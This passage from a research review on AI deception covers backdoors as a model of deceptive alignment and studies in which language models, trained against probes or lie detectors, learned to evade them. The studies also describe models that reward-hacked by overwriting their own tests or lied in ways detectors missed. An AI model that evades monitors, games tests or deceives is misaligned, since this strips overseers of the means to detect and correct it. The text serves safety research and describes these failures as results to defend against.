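Christiano and colleagues studied backdoors partly as a model of deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves well when it sees signs that it is in training and badly otherwise. Here, f is a fully cooperative model, f* is the deceptive one, and the trigger is an input that reveals that training is over. They think that ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like iO, but that a trained model could well be obfuscated in the looser sense of being very hard to understand.

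The comparison also fails in a way that hurts the defender, because the defender's guarantees require a randomly chosen trigger and a deceptive model's trigger is not chosen at random. The defence that learns a fresh copy of the function is especially doubtful, because if learning from the training data produced the deceptive behaviour, learning again may reproduce it. Christiano and colleagues have more hope for mechanistic defences, which might recognise the part of a model that detects whether the model is in training, but they have few examples.

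Developers have one advantage over the defender in the game because they can study the whole training process. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that this can matter. Suppose an attacker plants a backdoor only by adding training examples, labelled according to a secret rule for what counts as a trigger. If training succeeds, the model has learned the rule from those examples, so a defender with the same number of labelled examples could run the same training and recover a close approximation to the rule. If the rule is too hard to learn, training can't install it either.

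Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When the secret was a single position in the text, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together. When the rule was based on a hard cryptographic problem, neither the attacker nor the defender did better than chance. The proof does not cover backdoors that someone writes directly into the weights, or plants by tampering with the randomness used in training, as in the undetectable backdoor of 2022.

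A cryptographic secret is therefore unlikely to protect a flaw that comes only from ordinary training data. But the defender in Kaneko's proof already has examples of the trigger, which a developer unaware of the flaw would not have. Retraining the model would only produce a second model with the same unknown flaw. None of these theorems covers a developer who uses a monitor of the model's internals as part of training. Such training could favour weights that the monitor misreads.

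## Do models learn to evade monitors that read their internals?

Some models learn to evade these monitors if their training penalises them for setting one off. Others give up the unwanted behaviour instead, and researchers have begun to work out which conditions lead to each result. The fourth premise, that the advantage of white-box access lasts when developers train a model under observation, therefore holds only some of the time.

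Cipher designers never had to worry about a cipher learning to evade analysis, because a cipher does not change when someone studies it. A model in training changes at every step, and if a monitor's verdict affects the reward, it also affects which changes training keeps.

### How a penalty can favour concealment

In the simplest arrangement, the reward for a reply is

R = S − λM

where S is the score for the task, M is 1 if the monitor fires and 0 if it doesn't, and λ is the size of the penalty. A model that cheats can avoid the penalty by no longer cheating. It can also avoid the penalty by cheating in a way that the monitor misses, which is monitor evasion. M is 0 in both cases, and the formula has no other term for whether the cheating continues.

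Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on programming problems with a loophole that let it overwrite the tests of its own code. A reply earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiled, and in a typical run it lost 3 if the monitor fired. Suppose the monitor is right 90% of the time. A reply that cheats then earns on average

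3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

An honest attempt succeeded about 35% of the time. If it also sets off a false alarm 10% of the time, it earns

0.35 × 3 + 0.5 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

Honesty earns more points here. But if the model finds by chance a form of cheating that the monitor catches only half the time, cheating earns 2 points on average and training favours it. The break-even point is a detection rate of 75%. This can happen without the model knowing that a monitor exists, because replies that happen to escape it earn more and training makes similar replies more likely.

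A monitor's errors therefore matter more if they follow a pattern. Wong and colleagues simulated monitors by reversing some of the correct verdicts at random, which left no pattern to exploit. Simulated monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy did at least as well as real monitors whose accuracy before training was the same or higher. Probes that fail on particular kinds of text, as many deception probes do, are much easier to exploit than their average accuracy suggests.

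### Evasion with and without training

Models trained against a monitor sometimes learn to evade it. In *AI Deception*, a survey of the field, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) list the evasion of oversight tools as one of three grand challenges. Researchers have also tested internal monitors by training models to hide from them, and Chen, Fang and colleagues conclude that the monitors remain vulnerable to such models.

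Evasion that arose without such training would be more worrying, because developers could not prevent it by keeping their monitors out of training. Nobody appears to have reported it in a released model. *LLMs Learn to Evade Latent Monitors from Prior Feedback Alone* (2026) finds that off-the-shelf models do not yet evade an internal monitor unaided, but recommends watching for the ability in new models. Anthropic did find unstated reasoning about grading in Claude Mythos Preview, but it was aimed at a grader of the model's output, and a tool that read the model's activations revealed it.

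The lack of reports is only weak evidence, since a monitor that a model had evaded would show nothing unusual. Only a second tool or an incident would reveal the evasion. Outsiders also know little about how companies use monitors in training. In *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, the non-profit research group FAR.AI asks companies to disclose more about this.

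### When a lie detector makes a model honest

FAR.AI has studied when training with a lie detector leads to honesty. For *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) built a set of about 65,000 examples, each with background information, a question, a truthful answer and a lie. In one example, a company's app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened recently.

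The researchers trained a linear probe on 5% of the examples and used it to help label the rest. This imitates a company with two groups of labellers. The cheaper group prefers lies when it fails to notice them, and the more expensive group checks whatever the probe flags. A truthful answer scored 1 point, a lie the probe missed scored 2, and a lie it detected scored −1.

If the probe catches a share r of all lies, a typical lie is worth

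2(1 − r) − r = 2 − 3r

This is less than 1 whenever the detection rate r is above one third, so a model that lied without regard to the probe would then do worse than an honest one.

In practice the probe had to be much better than that. Cundy and Gleave first used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to each question and training favours the ones that score highest. When the probe caught less than about 70% of lies, the trained models lied in more than 85% of their answers and nearly always escaped the probe, evidently because they had learned to tell lies it tended to miss. With a probe that caught 95%, only 8% of answers were lies.

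The results were quite different with DPO, which trains a model on pairs of answers written in advance. At realistic detection rates, fewer than 25% of answers were lies. Because the model never tries out its own answers during training, it has little chance to discover which lies the probe misses. It can still learn that labellers often prefer lies, and it gradually lied more as the probe got worse. However, DPO generally produces less capable models than methods like GRPO.

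A third influence was how far training let the model move from its starting point. GRPO maximises

J = R − βD

where D measures how much the model's answers differ from those of an earlier reference model, and β sets the price of differing. With a probe that caught about 70% of lies, models trained with β below 0.05 gave undetected lies about 90% of the time. The share fell towards zero as β rose. With a probe that caught about 90%, β mattered much less. A high β helps only if the reference model is honest, and Cundy and Gleave note that developers have been using lower and lower values to train reasoning models.

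They recommend a detection rate above 90%, but reaching it means more false alarms. Their probe caught about 68% of lies when it flagged one truthful answer in 1,000, and 91% when it flagged one in 100. A company that pays experts to review every alarm therefore has a financial reason to choose the lower detection rate, which trains its model to lie.

Detectors may also be unable to meet the target for the lies that matter most. Language models wrote the lies in this data set on request, and detectors do much worse on lies that models tell without instruction. The highest AUROC for such lies in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* was 0.72. If the scores of lies and honest replies followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with that AUROC would have to flag about two thirds of honest replies to catch 90% of the lies.

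Cundy and Gleave mostly used an 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 and found no clear trend when they compared it with two smaller models. They suspect that more capable models would need fewer examples to learn what escapes a detector. They also found that replacing the model that predicted rewards during training with a more accurate one generally led to more lying at the same detection rate.

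### Whether the activations themselves change

The probe in that study read the original model's activations, not those of the model being trained, so the trained models could evade it only by changing what they wrote. A probe that reads the model being trained can also fail if the model's activations shift while its behaviour stays the same.

FAR.AI examined this risk in a 2026 follow-up, *The Obfuscation Atlas*, using reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can score. According to FAR.AI's summary, there was surprisingly little evasion of probes. FAR.AI gives two reasons. First, a model uses its internal representations for its ordinary work, so suppressing them tends to make it less capable, and new ones are hard to learn late in training. Second, ordinary reinforcement learning puts less pressure on activations than on outputs because it rewards the reply as a whole.

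Wong and colleagues found otherwise in their programming task, where an ordinary penalty was enough to make the activations drift until the probe gave lower scores to the same behaviour, and most runs still ended in cheating. However, the order of events gives FAR.AI's explanation some support. The model first exploited the probe's existing mistakes, and its activations shifted only after cheating had become common. Wong and colleagues tested only one model, with 4 billion weights, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

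They also found that weak penalties did not stop the cheating, while strong ones suppressed more of it but made drift more likely. With one of the strongest settings, 40% of runs ended up giving almost only wrong answers. Discarding the replies that a probe flagged, so that they had no effect on the weights, prevented drift altogether, but the model could still learn to cheat in ways the probe had missed from the start.

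Wong and colleagues then applied these lessons to two other tasks. One rewarded a model for agreeing with patients who suggested a wrong diagnosis. When they used easier questions and a more sensitive probe, and discarded flagged answers instead of penalizing them, the model agreed with wrong diagnoses no more often than one trained without the faulty reward, and its accuracy fell by only 1.2 percentage points. The other task rewarded biographies for containing many facts, true or not. The improved method reduced fabrication on this task by only 9 points. The probe had caught 68% of the bad cases in its own training data but only about 30% of those that appeared as the model learned to cheat.

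A low probe score after training is therefore hard to interpret. *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) re-examined 266 training runs that FAR.AI had released. It compared the probe's score on the trained model's activations with its score when the original model reads the same text. If the second score is much higher, the activations may have changed more than the behaviour. Some runs with a low first score had a large gap between the two. A small gap does not prove honesty either, because the trained model may be writing text that misleads the probe whichever model reads it.

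Monitoring a frozen copy of the original model during training may help prevent evasion. In *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), a Goodfire team trained Gemma 3 12B to withdraw or correct doubtful claims, with rewards from probes on such a copy. Training could change the copy's activations only by changing the text it read. The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%, but only 10 percentage points of this came from the model making fewer errors initially. Most of the rest came from putting the model's corrections into the text as it wrote.

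The reward probes worked about as well on the trained model as on the original. Prasad and colleagues conclude that in this case it was easier for the model to learn the behaviour than to evade the probes, but accept that more training might change this. Goodfire has a commercial interest in the method. It cost about one ninetieth as much as having a large language model with web search check the claims.

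### Keeping monitors out of training

A developer can avoid direct selection pressure by never using a monitor's verdict as a reward or penalty. Some AI safety researchers object so strongly to training on a model's internals that they call it "the most forbidden technique". Nanda (2026) argues against treating it as a taboo in *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training*. All training relies on imperfect measures of good behaviour, and internals might help specify things that outputs can't, such as whether a model behaved well only because it knew someone was watching.

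A commenter on Nanda's post answered that developers most need a detector that wasn't used in training. The commenter argued that a developer who trains against bad outputs can still check the model's written reasoning and then its activations, but has nothing further to check after training against the activations. Nanda replied that "internals" covers many tools, and that others might still work after one had failed.

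Nanda expected the engineering needed to do this to be awkward enough to deter companies unless the benefit was large, but another commenter estimated that it would take a few days at most.

Some selection remains even when the monitor's verdict is kept out of the reward. FAR.AI suggests using lie detectors to find failures and then improving the training method, and a developer who does this will keep the versions that pass. Suppose half of all versions are flawed, and a monitor misses 10% of those and raises no false alarms. Of the versions it passes, 0.05 / 0.55, or about 9%, are flawed. If nine in ten versions are flawed to begin with, about 47% of those that pass are flawed.

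This is still much safer than a penalty, because the monitor still misses the same 10% and no version has been rewarded in training for escaping it. But the developer keeps any flaws the monitor cannot detect, much as IBM's designers did with the DES tables.

### Reserve monitors and refitted probes

A developer could train against some monitors and keep others in reserve to check the result, as Cundy and Gleave recommend. This works only if the reserve monitors make different mistakes from the ones used in training. Wong and colleagues tested this with language models that read replies and judged whether the replies cheated. The judge used in training lost 43% of its accuracy, and three judges not used in training lost between 30% and 34%. These judges read text, so the figures may not apply to probes, but they show that a monitor can lose accuracy even if it was never used in training.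 If the developer retrains the model every time a reserve monitor raises an alarm, the model is being trained against that monitor too.

Fitting new probes after each stage of training works if training has only shifted the activations. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), a model trained against a fixed probe could score well on that probe while still complying with harmful requests. New probes fitted from scratch could still detect the harmfulness. When the researchers kept updating the probes during training, the model became safer and more honest, and new probes still worked afterwards.

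That last result is encouraging because Nanda had expected constantly updating a probe to be riskier than keeping it fixed. A fixed probe puts pressure on one direction in the activations, whereas an updated probe might eventually push a model towards representations that no simple probe can read. This did not happen in that study, though it might with longer training or a more capable model.

Refitting also requires new labelled examples, and the probes may not last long. Wong and colleagues trained a probe on cheating from three earlier runs. When they repeated those runs with the probe in place, the model did not cheat and its activations did not drift. In seven new runs, which differed mainly in the order of the training data, the probe still suppressed cheating, but the activations drifted about as much as with the original probe. If nobody had recognised an unwanted aim, developers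 would have no examples to fit a probe to.

### Tools that learn to reconstruct activations

A natural-language autoencoder does not need labelled examples of the flaw, because it learns to describe an activation well enough for another model to rebuild it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that this may make it more honest than the model it reads. A deceptive model could answer falsely when asked whether it suspects a test, but the autoencoder is trained to describe whatever is in the activation. It can also pick up information in forms that a linear probe misses. Autoencoders trained on an early snapshot of a model seem to work on later ones, which would reduce the need for refitting, but the researchers have not studied this carefully.

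The main drawback is computing time. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning stage alone took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Because the finished tool is also slow, a developer would have to choose which tokens to examine and could miss the important ones. Some information may also be impossible to put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that, for example, a model with a planted backdoor may be unable to describe its own trigger, even when other tools can detect it.

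Reconstruction also protects the autoencoder only while its descriptions are not used in the reward. If a developer had another model search the descriptions for signs of deception and penalised any it found, the autoencoder would become part of a detector, and training would favour activations whose descriptions showed no such signs.
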